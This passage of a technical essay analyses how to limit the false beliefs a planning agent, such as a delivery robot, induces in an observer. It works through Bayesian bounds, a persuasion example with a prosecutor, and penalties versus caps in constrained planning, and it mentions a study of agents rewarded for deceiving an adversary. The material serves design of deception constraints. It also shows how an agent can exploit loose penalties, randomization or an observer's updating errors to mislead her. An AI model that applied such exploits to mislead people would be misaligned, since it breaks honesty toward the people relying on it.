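compared with a prior of 0.5. Her average false mass falls from 0.5 to 0.36. Since the average false mass can never rise, every policy satisfies an average movement cap on it, even with m = 0. A designer who expects a policy-aware Bayesian observer can leave that limit out. The argument also covers long plans, because a whole history of observations counts as one signal.

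Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove more than a statement about averages. They compare Alice, who does not know the state, with Carroll, who does, and ask how each expects Alice's posterior to turn out. If Q is her posterior on the true hypothesis, then

$$P(Q = q \mid \theta^*) = \frac{q}{p}\, P(Q = q)$$

By Bayes' rule, Alice's posterior on the truth is proportional to the ratio of its actual probability to the probability she expects. With a prior of 0.5, a posterior of 0.1 on the truth occurs only a fifth as often as she expects, and a posterior of 0.9 occurs 1.8 times as often. Her posterior on the truth is therefore less likely to fall below any given level than she would predict.

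### Falsehoods that become more believable on average

The guarantee covers the observer's belief in the complete true hypothesis, and therefore the total probability she gives to false hypotheses, but not her belief in each false hypothesis separately. Suppose she gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, the robot is going to A, and it truthfully tells her that it is not going to C. Her belief in B is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2, although the total probability she gives to false hypotheses falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A limit of 0.1 on how far her belief in B may move would forbid this honest and useful statement.

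The guarantee can also fail when the true proposition covers several hypotheses. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, which we can read as a robot's possible destinations: B, the front entrance of A and the back entrance of A. The robot turns left with probability 3/8 if it is going to B, 3/4 if it is going to the front entrance and 1/2 if it is going to the back entrance. The observer only wants to know whether it is going to A. A left turn raises her belief in A from 2/3 to 10/13, and any other move lowers it to 6/11. A robot bound for the back entrance turns left half the time, so her belief in A averages 0.657, slightly below the initial 2/3. This happens because a left turn mostly indicates the front entrance, and a robot bound for the back entrance doesn't turn left often enough to benefit.

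More observations usually correct such errors. In a second paper, *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2022) track the average belief in one false parameter value as data accumulate. For a wide class of statistical models, this average eventually falls with every new observation, but it may not fall at first. In several cases, they show that it has a single peak. A plan that ends early could leave the observer near that peak, so a limit on belief in a specific falsehood can still restrict the agent even when the observer knows its policy.

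### How often the observer can be badly wrong

Averages leave open how often the observer ends up far from the truth. Consider her odds on a false hypothesis f against the true one, q(f)/q(θ\*). Evidence e multiplies these odds by P(e | f)/P(e | θ\*), a ratio now often called the Bayes factor, as *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) explains. When θ\* is true, the average multiplier is

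$$\sum_e P(e \mid \theta^*)\,\frac{P(e \mid f)}{P(e \mid \theta^*)} = \sum_e P(e \mid f) = 1$$

(The sum is less than 1 if some evidence can occur under f but not under θ\*.) The odds on a falsehood may therefore go up or down but stay the same on average, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Mathematicians call this a martingale, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that posterior odds have this property.

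Jean Ville showed in 1939 how rarely such a process can grow large. In the words of *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), the odds of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets are "no more than 50/50". To see why, let the gambler stop as soon as she has k times her original stake. Her average holdings are still no more than the stake, because stopping early does not turn fair bets into favourable ones. If she reaches the target with probability P, her average holdings are at least Pk stakes, so P is at most 1/k. For the observer,

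$$P\left(\frac{q_t(f)}{q_t(\theta^*)} \ge k\,\frac{p(f)}{p(\theta^*)} \text{ at some time } t \;\Big|\; \theta^*\right) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

The bound also holds for the odds of all the falsehoods together against the truth, because these are the sum of the odds of each falsehood against the truth.

If the observer starts with a false mass of 0.5, her odds are 1 to 1. To reach a false mass of 0.7, her odds must grow to 7 to 3, which happens with probability at most 3/7, about 0.43. Reaching 0.95 requires odds of 19 to 1, which happens with probability at most 1/19, about 0.05. With the same prior, a chance limit with ε = 0.05 is redundant for any cap above 20/21, about 0.952, however long the plan runs. An observer who starts with a false mass of 0.9 is less well protected, because she could reach 0.95 with probability up to 9/19, about 0.47.

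Francetich and Kreps derive a looser bound from the logarithmic version of their result. At a given time, the probability assigned to the truth is below δ with probability at most ln p/ln δ. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.23, more than four times the bound of 1/19 above.

The 1/k bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose that at some junction robots bound for B always turn left and robots bound for A turn left 3/7 of the time. An observer who knows this and sees a left turn assigns B probability 1/(1 + 3/7) = 0.7, so robots bound for A raise her belief in B to 0.7 in 3/7 of cases, which is the most the bound allows. The bound is met exactly only if the odds never jump past the target, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out for tests based on likelihood ratios. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid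 inference* (2022) nevertheless calls the bound "quite tight" in practice.

These results depend on the observer using the agent's true probabilities. A robot that always takes S multiplies a fixed-model observer's odds on B by 4 every time, whereas the bound would allow this at most one time in four.

### Persuasion by a sender whose methods are known

The robots that turn left 3/7 of the time mislead the observer as often as they can, even though the observer knows exactly what they do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this kind of problem in general. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order,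 and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

The judge always acquits if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals everything. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. After a "guilty" result the judge's belief in guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, just enough to convict, and after an "innocent" result it is 0. With this investigation she convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

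The 1/k bound also gives a limit of 3/7. The judge starts with odds of 3 to 7 on guilt and convicts at odds of 1 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of 7/3 for an innocent defendant to be convicted. The guarantee about averages also holds, but it does not prevent harm when the observer acts on a threshold. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's average belief in guilt falls from 0.3 to 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21, yet 43% of innocent defendants are convicted, compared with none if the prosecutor had stayed silent.

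Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule restricts the posteriors a sender can produce only by requiring their average to equal the prior, a condition they call *Bayes-plausibility*. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior. The sender can produce any distribution τ of posteriors that meets this condition by sending the message for posterior μ in state ω with probability μ(ω)τ(μ)/p(ω), where p is the prior.

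The sender can therefore choose a distribution of posteriors directly, and can find the best one from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The lowest concave curve that lies on or above this graph is called the concave closure, and its height at the prior is the most the sender can obtain. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. At a belief of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

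The sender must commit to an investigation before seeing the result and cannot distort or conceal the result afterwards. For a planning agent, the corresponding assumption is that it follows the policy the observer knows. If the agent could switch policies without the observer knowing, she would be a fixed-model observer with an outdated model.

A receiver who understands the sender's policy imposes some honesty on it without any outside rule. Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a receiver who tries to name the true state when all states are equally likely at first. Let μ(x̂ | x) be the probability that she names x̂ when the truth is x. Whatever the sender does,

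$$\mu(\hat{x} \mid \hat{x}) \ge \mu(\hat{x} \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x, \hat{x}$$

The receiver names x̂ after a message only if that message is at least as likely under x̂ as under any other state, and summing over such messages gives the inequality. Deori and Kulkarni call these inequalities *trust constraints*. They also prove the converse, that a sender can achieve any μ that satisfies the constraints, at least in the limit. A linear program over μ therefore gives the sender's best attainable payoff. The constraints compare x̂ with only one alternative at a time, so with ten possible states, the receiver could still be wrong nine times in ten when she names x̂.

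### The prosecutor under a cap

Kamenica and Gentzkow put no limit on the judge's beliefs. Suppose the probability she assigns to the false possibility can never exceed c, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The results below are new calculations based on their example.

Let q be the judge's belief in guilt after a message. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the prosecutor must sometimes send that message about guilty defendants and sometimes about innocent ones, because otherwise a judge who knew the prosecutor's policy would be certain. The cap must then hold whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, as it had to hold in both cases for the robot that was unsure whether a door was locked, so q must lie between 1 − c and c. The admissible beliefs are therefore 0, 1 and everything from 1 − c to c.

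| Cap c | Admissible beliefs in guilt | Highest conviction rate | Can the judge stay at her prior of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0, 0.2 to 0.8, 1 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0, 0.4 to 0.6, 1 | 60% | No |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% | No |
| 0.4 | 0, 1 | 30% | No |

The prosecutor's best investigation uses only the beliefs 0 and 0.5, so any cap of at least 0.5 still allows it. If the cap is below 0.5, the middle interval disappears, he has to reveal everything, and the conviction rate drops to 30%. Tightening the cap from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore does not help innocent defendants, but lowering it further to 0.49 protects all of them from conviction.

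The effect of a cap depends on whether it is below the belief at which the observer acts. If the judge convicted only at 0.9, an unrestricted prosecutor could obtain convictions in 0.3/0.9 of cases, about 33%, and any cap below 0.9 would reduce the rate to 30%. To choose a useful cap, the designer needs to know how the observer will act on her beliefs.

A cap below 0.7 also sets a minimum on how much the prosecutor must disclose, because it rules out silence. If he says nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3, so when the defendant is guilty she assigns 0.7 to the false belief that the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor can't solve this by speaking up only about guilty defendants, because a judge who knows his policy would then treat silence as proof of innocence.

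Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, analyse minimum requirements of this kind for senders whose payoff depends only on the average state the receiver expects. In a standard case where the payoff curve is S-shaped, the best policy reveals some states and censors the others. A higher required minimum shrinks the censored region, whereas a cap on the judge's false belief has no effect on the prosecutor's best policy until the cap crosses the judge's threshold.

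The admissible set has gaps because a policy-aware Bayesian observer is calibrated. If she is 80% sure that a robot is going to A, then one in five of the robots that leave her in that state are going to B, and in those cases she is 80% sure of something false. An every-case cap of 0.6 that applies to both kinds of robot therefore forbids a belief of 0.8 in A. It allows only near-even doubt and complete certainty, so a robot that gradually revealed its goal would lead her through forbidden beliefs. If the cap applies only when the robot is going to A, her belief in B just has to stay at or below the cap, and a robot going to A can reveal its goal gradually.

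The admissible set is not convex, so a blend of two admissible beliefs may be inadmissible. With a cap of 0.6, the judge may hold a belief of 0 or 0.5, but not 0.25. A prosecutor who merged the messages that lead to beliefs of 0 and 0.5 into one vaguer message could break a limit that both messages had satisfied.

### Averages, and the number of messages needed

Babichenko and colleagues work out how many different messages a sender needs when there are k states and the designer restricts the posteriors. For every-case limits, k messages are enough, as in the problem without limits. For m average limits, k + m messages are enough, and some problems need that many. Doval and Skreta had already extended earlier tools to several constraints in *Constrained Information Design* (2018) and used them to bound the number of posteriors a designer needs.

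Choosing probabilities for the possible posteriors is a linear program, so some optimal solution gives positive probability to no more posteriors than there are constraints. Bayes-plausibility provides k constraints. An every-case limit only removes some posteriors, but each average limit adds a constraint and may require another message. Le Treust and Tomala (2017) explain the extra message geometrically in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*. One average constraint adds a dimension to the space in which the sender takes the concave closure, so the sender may need one more point to reach the optimum.

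The bound of k for every-case limits applies to the prosecutor because Babichenko and colleagues require the admissible set to be defined by continuous functions of the posterior, but not to be convex. The distance from a posterior to the nearest admissible belief is such a function, and the limit requires this distance to be zero.

A limit on average false mass also fits their framework. When the observer's posterior is q, the truth is θ with probability q(θ), so her expected false mass is Σq(θ)(1 − q(θ)), or 2q(1 − q) for the judge. If the prosecutor says nothing, the judge's expected false mass is 0.42. His best unrestricted investigation leaves her posterior at 0.5 in 60% of cases and makes her certain in the rest, which gives an average of 0.30.

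Suppose the designer lowers the allowed average to C = 0.15. One way to solve the problem is to subtract a penalty for each unit of false mass from the prosecutor's payoff and take the concave closure of the result. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) credits this approach to Doval and Skreta and notes that the right penalty per unit depends on the prior. Here it is 1. The adjusted payoff is 0 at a belief of 0, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at a belief of 0.5, and 1 at a belief of 1. These three points lie on a straight line, and the adjusted payoff is never above that line, so a mixture of the three beliefs is optimal.

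The prosecutor brings the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5 in 30% of cases, and makes her certain of guilt in 15% and certain of innocence in 55%. Her average belief is 0.3, as it must be, her average false mass is 0.15, and she convicts 45% of the time. He uses three messages, which is the maximum of k + m for k = 2 states and m = 1 average limit. For any limit C up to 0.30, the conviction rate is 0.3 + C. Tightening an average limit therefore reduces convictions gradually, whereas tightening the every-case cap drops the conviction rate from 60% to 30% at a single point.

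A chance limit works in a similar way. Suppose the judge's false belief may exceed 0.4 in at most 10% of cases. The prosecutor brings her belief in guilt to 0.6 in a quarter of cases and reveals the truth in the rest. At 0.6, her false belief exceeds 0.4 only when the defendant is innocent, which happens in 40% of those cases, or 10% of all cases. She convicts in 40% of cases, 10 points more than under full disclosure. The extra convictions are all wrongful, so here ε directly limits how often an innocent person is convicted.

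The sender's payoff function determines how much more the sender gains under an average limit than under an every-case limit with the same threshold. In an example by Babichenko and colleagues, two states are equally likely, q is the probability the receiver assigns to state 1, and the limit on q is 1/2 + e. The sender's payoff is 0 up to q = 1/2 and 2q − 1 above it. Bayes-plausibility requires q to average 1/2, so the average limit has no effect, and the sender can reveal everything for an average payoff of 1/2. Under the every-case limit, the best policy leaves q at either 0 or 1/2 + e and yields an average payoff of 2e/(1 + 2e). With e = 0.05, that is about 0.09, less than a fifth of the payoff under the average limit. The ratio of the average-limit payoff to the every-case payoff grows without bound as e approaches 0.

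The example also shows a weakness of average limits on belief in a fixed proposition. If the average runs over all the states the observer considers possible, her expected belief in the proposition always equals her prior. The limit therefore permits everything if its threshold is at or above the prior, and nothing otherwise. An average limit on false belief has to count belief in the proposition only in states where the proposition is false, as the limit on the judge's false mass does.

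Under two conditions, Babichenko and colleagues can bound how much payoff the sender loses when limits must hold in every case rather than on average. Blending two posteriors must never reduce the sender's payoff by more than a factor of M, and each limit must apply to a convex function of the posterior, so that blending never raises the function's average value. One can then take the best policy under the average limits and repeatedly blend a posterior that exceeds a limit with one that is below it, until every posterior complies. Enforcing each limit this way reduces the payoff by at most a factor of M, so with m limits the resulting policy keeps at least 1/M^m of the original payoff. For welfare in an online advertising auction, M is 2, so replacing one average limit with an every-case limit loses at most half the welfare.

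This bound does not hold for false mass. A message proving guilt and one proving innocence each leave no false mass, but if the sender blends them, the receiver no longer knows which is true. Repairing a policy by blending its messages can therefore create the false beliefs the limit is meant to prevent. The prosecutor's payoff also does not satisfy the condition on M, because blending beliefs of 0 and 0.5 loses him every conviction.

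### Computing a policy

Babichenko and colleagues give an algorithm for problems with a small number of states. It divides the space of possible beliefs into cells small enough that the sender's payoff barely changes within each, and uses the corners of the cells as candidate posteriors. A linear program then assigns a probability to each candidate so as to maximise the sender's average payoff, subject to Bayes-plausibility and the average limits. The resulting policy comes within ε of the best payoff, satisfies Bayes-plausibility exactly and exceeds each limit by at most ε.

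For a fixed ε, the running time grows polynomially with the number of limits if the payoff is continuous or consists of a few constant pieces. Under stronger conditions, which cover limits on entropy and KL divergence, it also grows polynomially in 1/ε. Both results assume a fixed number of states. If each probability in a belief is a multiple of 0.05, there are 21 possible beliefs for two states, 10,626 for five and about 10 million for ten. Babichenko and colleagues cite a hardness result implying that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the best payoff well in time polynomial in the number of states.

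The algorithm needs the tolerance because some limits have only one exact solution, which a grid can easily miss. If some policy satisfies every average limit with room to spare, Babichenko and colleagues can remove the tolerance and meet the limits exactly. They cannot do this for an every-case limit rewritten as an average one, because no policy can satisfy the rewritten limit with room to spare.

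A small tolerance in the posterior can permit a large false belief. Under a cap of 0.4, the judge's belief in guilt must be 0 or 1. A policy that leaves her at 0.01 is only 0.01 away from an admissible belief, but in one such case in a hundred the defendant is guilty and she gives innocence a probability of 0.99. With two hypotheses, this is simple to fix by deleting the inadmissible candidates and including 0, 1 − c, c and 1 in the grid, along with any belief at which the observer changes her action.

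### An observer who misapplies Bayes' rule

An observer who knows the agent's policy may still update her beliefs incorrectly. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) revisits the prosecutor example with a judge who raises her prior to the power α and the likelihoods to the power β before combining them. Bayes' rule is the case α = β = 1. If α is below 1, she gives too little weight to her prior, an error known as base-rate neglect.

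Base-rate neglect pulls the observer towards even odds at every update. With α = 1/2 and β = 1, an investigation that reveals nothing changes her odds on guilt from 3/7 to the square root of 3/7, which raises her belief from 0.30 to 0.40. That change could exceed a movement cap of 0.05, although the same investigation would satisfy any cap if she were Bayesian, because her belief would not move.

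The prosecutor can exploit this error. With one investigation, he can get 65% of innocent defendants and 76% of all defendants convicted, whereas a Bayesian judge would convict 43% of the innocent. If he first presents an investigation that reveals nothing and then a well-chosen second one, the rates rise to 81% and 87%. All these figures assume a prior of 0.3, and all but the 43% use Kobayashi's rule. Kobayashi proves that the prosecutor gains by sending information in steps when α is below 1 but not when α is 1 or more, whatever the value of β.

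His main theorem is that, within a broad class of updating rules, timing never matters to any sender exactly when the rule leads to the same belief whether the observer processes several signals together or one after another. A judge with α = 1 and β = 2 follows such a rule, so the prosecutor gains nothing by splitting up his evidence. But she overreacts to evidence, and a single investigation can lead her to convict 65% of innocent defendants, compared with the 43% that the 1/k bound allows for a Bayesian.

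## Should the planner pay for false belief or be forbidden to cause it?

Under a cap of 0.7, the delivery robot may not leave the observer more than 70% sure of something false, however much time or fuel that would save. The designer could instead penalize false belief and let the robot weigh that penalty against others, such as those for time and fuel. The two approaches lead to the same policies under some conditions, but not on the three routes.

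Assume a fixed-model observer again, so that S, M and L cost 4, 5.5 and 7 and leave her belief in B at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Write J(π) for the expected cost of a policy π and b(π) for her expected false belief under it. The two problems are then

$$\text{penalty:}\;\; \min_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + w\,b(\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{limit:}\;\; \min_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; b(\pi) \le C$$

The weight w is the cost the designer would accept to lower the observer's false belief from 1 to 0. The limit shown applies to the average false belief. For a robot that always takes the same route, this is equivalent to capping false belief in every case, because each route leads to only one posterior.

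### A route that no weight selects

The table gives the cost of each route plus the penalty for false belief.

| Weight w | S | M | L | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | S |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 7.6 | S |
| 5 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 | S and L |
| 10 | 12 | 11.5 | 9 | L |

The robot takes S when the weight on false belief is below 5 and L when it is above 5. It never takes M, although M is the lowest-cost single route under a cap of 0.7. M costs 1.5 more than S and lowers the false belief by 0.2, so it is better than S only if the weight is above 7.5. L costs another 1.5 and lowers the belief by a further 0.4, so M is better than L only if the weight is below 3.75, and no weight meets both conditions.

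A graph of cost against false belief shows why. The straight line from S to L has a cost of 5 at a false belief of 0.6, and M lies above it at 5.5. If M cost 4.8 instead, it would lie below the line, and the planner would choose it at any weight between 4 and 5.5.

The same thing can happen when the choices are continuous. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε. The answer is arcsin ε, but minimizing cos x + w sin x gives π/2 for every weight below 1 and 0 for every weight above 1. They explain that, in general, a fixed weight reaches only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. To check whether the desired trade-off is one of these, the designer would have to know the curve around the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

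Jumps also occur in larger problems. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) have the opposite aim of making an adversary mistake a decoy for the one real agent in a computer network. Their planner receives a weighted bonus for behaving differently from an honest planner. An adversary using deep learning identified the real agent in all 100 runs at weights up to 0.3, in none at 0.4 or 0.5, and in 42 at 0.9. The effect of raising the weight was thus abrupt and not always as intended, perhaps because the bonus rewarded unusual behaviour directly and false belief only indirectly.

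### The multiplier that links them

To connect the two problems, one adds the limit to the cost with a weight λ ≥ 0, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(b(\pi) - C\big)$$

For a fixed λ, this is the penalized cost with w = λ, apart from the constant λC. Let d(λ) be its lowest value over all policies. The added term is zero or negative for any policy that respects the limit, so d(λ) cannot exceed the cost of the best such policy. The largest value of d(λ) is therefore the best lower bound on that cost that penalties can provide, and the difference between the bound and the cost is the *duality gap*.

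With C = 0.7, the three routes give

$$S:\; 4 + 0.1\lambda \qquad M:\; 5.5 - 0.1\lambda \qquad L:\; 7 - 0.5\lambda$$

The minimum of the three reaches its maximum at λ = 5, where S and L both equal 4.5. Among single routes that satisfy the limit, M has the lowest objective value, 5.5, so the duality gap is 1.

The gap disappears if the robot may choose at random. If it takes S with probability 5/6 and L otherwise, the observer's average false belief is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7, and the expected cost is 4 × 5/6 + 7 × 1/6 = 4.5. Since d(5) is also 4.5, no policy can do better under the average limit. The expected cost is 1 lower than with M, but in five runs out of six the observer's false belief ends at 0.8, which may be above the level the designer had in mind.

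For any average limit C between 0.2 and 0.8, the best mixture of S and L has a cost of 8 − 5C. Tightening the limit by 0.01 therefore adds 0.05 to the cost, so the multiplier is 5 per unit of belief. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe multipliers as prices in this sense. Their conditions for an optimal policy also require the multiplier to be zero whenever the policy stays strictly below the limit. If C is above 0.8, for instance, the robot can always take S, and the limit adds nothing to the cost. The penalty of 1 per unit of false mass in the prosecutor example was also a multiplier, and his conviction rate of 0.3 + C rose by 1 for each unit of C.

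These figures hold only for a fixed-model observer. An observer who knew about the mixture would give the first leg of S a probability of 5/6 if the goal is A and 16/30 if it is B, so her belief in B after S would be 0.39. After L, it would be 0.5, because robots bound for A would now take L just as often as robots bound for B. L, which best revealed the goal to the fixed-model observer, would therefore give her no information about it, and the average limit would no longer require the robot to randomize.

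### Longer plans as linear programs

With longer plans, a policy can be described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The *occupancy measure* gives these frequencies, counting later visits for less:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The expected reward is a weighted sum of the ν(s, a), and so is the average false belief if the observer's belief depends only on the state. The planner can then solve a linear program:

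$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,q(s) \le C$$

$$\text{and}\quad \sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \nu(s',a')\,T(s',a',s) \;\text{ for every } s$$

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and q(s) is the observer's false belief in that state. The last line makes visits to each state consistent with the transitions into it. In each state s, the policy chooses action a with probability ν(s, a) divided by the sum of ν over all actions in s.

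The linear program needs q to be a function of the state, as it is in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, where the planner uses such a program. If q depends on more than the state, the planner can work with product states, which include the observer's belief. To cap that belief in every run, the planner would set ν to zero wherever the belief exceeds c. The program would stay linear, but the planner could no longer offset a run at 0.8 with a run at 0.2.

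Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that limits on averages leave no duality gap when policies may randomize, rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of another policy, whose reward and limited quantities are the averages of the original two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, and the slope of a line touching its graph at the chosen limit gives the right penalty multiplier. For the robot, the lowest cost is 8 − 5C when it may randomize. When it has to commit to one route, the lowest cost is a step function of C that drops from 7 to 5.5 at C = 0.6 and to 4 at C = 0.8.

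Their proof is for a process with one given set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a planner must allow for a range of transition probabilities and the duality gap is positive. The gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. A planner that must allow for several possible observer models might face a similar gap, because the observer's updates are part of the transitions in a product state.

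Designers may also have good reasons to rule out random choices. Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, point out that doctors are generally not allowed to pick treatments at random for identical patients. In most of their finite-horizon test problems, forbidding randomization barely lowered the expected reward but greatly increased the computing time. In infinite-horizon problems, it tended to lower the reward and hardly affected the time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, proves that deciding whether any non-random policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so computation may still be slow in the worst case. Randomizing is also objectionable when the limit is on false belief, because the observers who end at 0.8 gain nothing from the accuracy of the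 one in six who ends at 0.2.

### Why the right weight is not enough

Even with no duality gap, a designer who knows the right multiplier may not get the right policy. At λ = 5, S, L and every mixture of the two have equal totals. A planner given a weight of 5 therefore has no reason to choose the 5/6 mixture and may return S, which breaks the average limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy earns the same against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

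Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can return or stay. Choosing by coin flip at every step solves the problem. Suppose the agent instead maximizes a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step at a site, with each site having its own weight. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays at that site forever. If both are below 1, it keeps returning to the base and spends only half its time at the two sites together, instead of two thirds. If both equal 1, all policies score the same. No fixed weighting therefore ensures that the agent meets the requirements.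 Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a broader class of goals, including constrained MDPs, cannot be expressed by any reward function that stays the same over time.

In 2019, Paternain and colleagues concluded that methods that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier converge to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers qualified this conclusion by showing that such methods need not converge to an optimal policy. The methods find the right multiplier, but the policy can keep switching between extremes.

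Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching by continuing to adjust the multiplier while the agent acts. After each period, the agent updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{q} - C)\big)$$

where q̄ is the average false belief during the period and η is a step size. (They state the rule for rewards that must stay above a threshold.) Suppose the robot makes many deliveries, each watched by a new observer, with η = 1 and C = 0.7. It starts at λ = 0 and takes S, which raises λ by 0.1 each time. After about 50 deliveries λ passes 5, and the robot takes L once. That lowers λ by 0.5, and it takes five more deliveries by S to bring λ back above 5. From then on the robot takes S five times out of six, the optimal proportion, without ever having calculated it.

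Under conditions similar to those of the 2019 theorem, this procedure meets the average limits in the long run with probability 1. Its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest amount by which the limited quantity can differ from its limit in one step. But the guarantee covers only long-run averages, and the robot's first 50 observers all end at 0.8.

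### Charging only for the excess

A different penalty does select M. The planner can charge for false belief only where it exceeds the cap:

$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(q - 0.7,\, 0)\big]$$

The penalty now raises the total for S to 4 + 0.1w and adds nothing to M or L. M is the best route for every w above 15. Optimization theorists call this an *exact penalty*, because a finite weight gives exactly the solution of the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues argue strongly against fixed weights on the limited quantity itself, but they accept penalties on violations as a principled method.

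The planner must calculate the excess for each outcome before averaging. If it calculated the excess from the average belief instead, the mixture of S and L, whose average belief is 0.7, would incur no penalty and would win at 4.5.

The weight still has to be large enough, which depends on the task. Let J₀ be the lowest cost of any policy and J₁ the lowest cost of a policy that always respects the cap. The chosen policy cannot have a higher penalized cost than the best compliant one, so

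$$\text{average excess} \;\le\; \frac{J_1 - J_0}{w}$$

For the robot, the bound is 1.5/w, so any weight above 15 brings it below 0.1 and excludes S. If S left the observer at 0.71 instead of 0.8, excluding it would require a weight above 150. The designer can keep the average excess small without knowing the routes in detail, but needs some idea of how much worse the robot's plan could be if it complied with the cap.

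### Why a weight does not carry over to another task

Suppose a designer tests the robot on these routes, finds that a linear penalty with weight 6 makes it take L, and keeps that weight in a larger building where every route costs twice as much but the observer's likelihoods are the same. S now totals 8 + 4.8 = 12.8 and L totals 14 + 1.2 = 15.2, so the robot takes S, and the observer's false belief is 0.8 instead of 0.2. A cap of 0.7 would select M in both buildings.

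A linear penalty with weight w limits the reward a robot gives up to at most w for each unit by which it lowers the observer's false belief. Kim and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for their deceptive agents, whose worst-case loss of reward grows in proportion to the weight. A designer who wants to protect performance can use such a bound to choose w. The bound gives the observer no comparable protection, because the robot will still cause any amount of false belief that gains enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

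Ramirez and colleagues measured how hard it is to hit a target by choosing a weight. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, using 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. When they let the multiplier adjust during training, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the weight that met the target most closely. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but argue that changing the weight changes the problem being solved, while changing the step size affects only how well the program solves it.

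They also object that a weight makes the designer's decision harder to see. Raising a cap from 0.7 to 0.8 visibly relaxes a requirement, and anyone can check whether the agent meets the new cap. Lowering a weight from 6 to 4 has a similar effect but looks like routine tuning.

### When each is appropriate

The case for a linear penalty is strongest when harm is proportional to false belief. If each unit of false belief does 5 units of harm, M has a total cost of 8.5 and is worse than both S and L, so a planner is right never to select it. A limit can be wasteful in such cases. If S left the observer at 0.701, a cap of 0.7 would add 1.5 to the robot's cost to lower her belief by 0.101, but almost all of that reduction would be below the level the designer had already accepted. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold.

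If the observer acts once her belief passes a threshold, as the judge does, a cap on belief describes the harm better, because the harm is not proportional to belief. If a pedestrian steps out when she is 70% sure that a car will stop, other pedestrians' strong doubts do not make her any safer.

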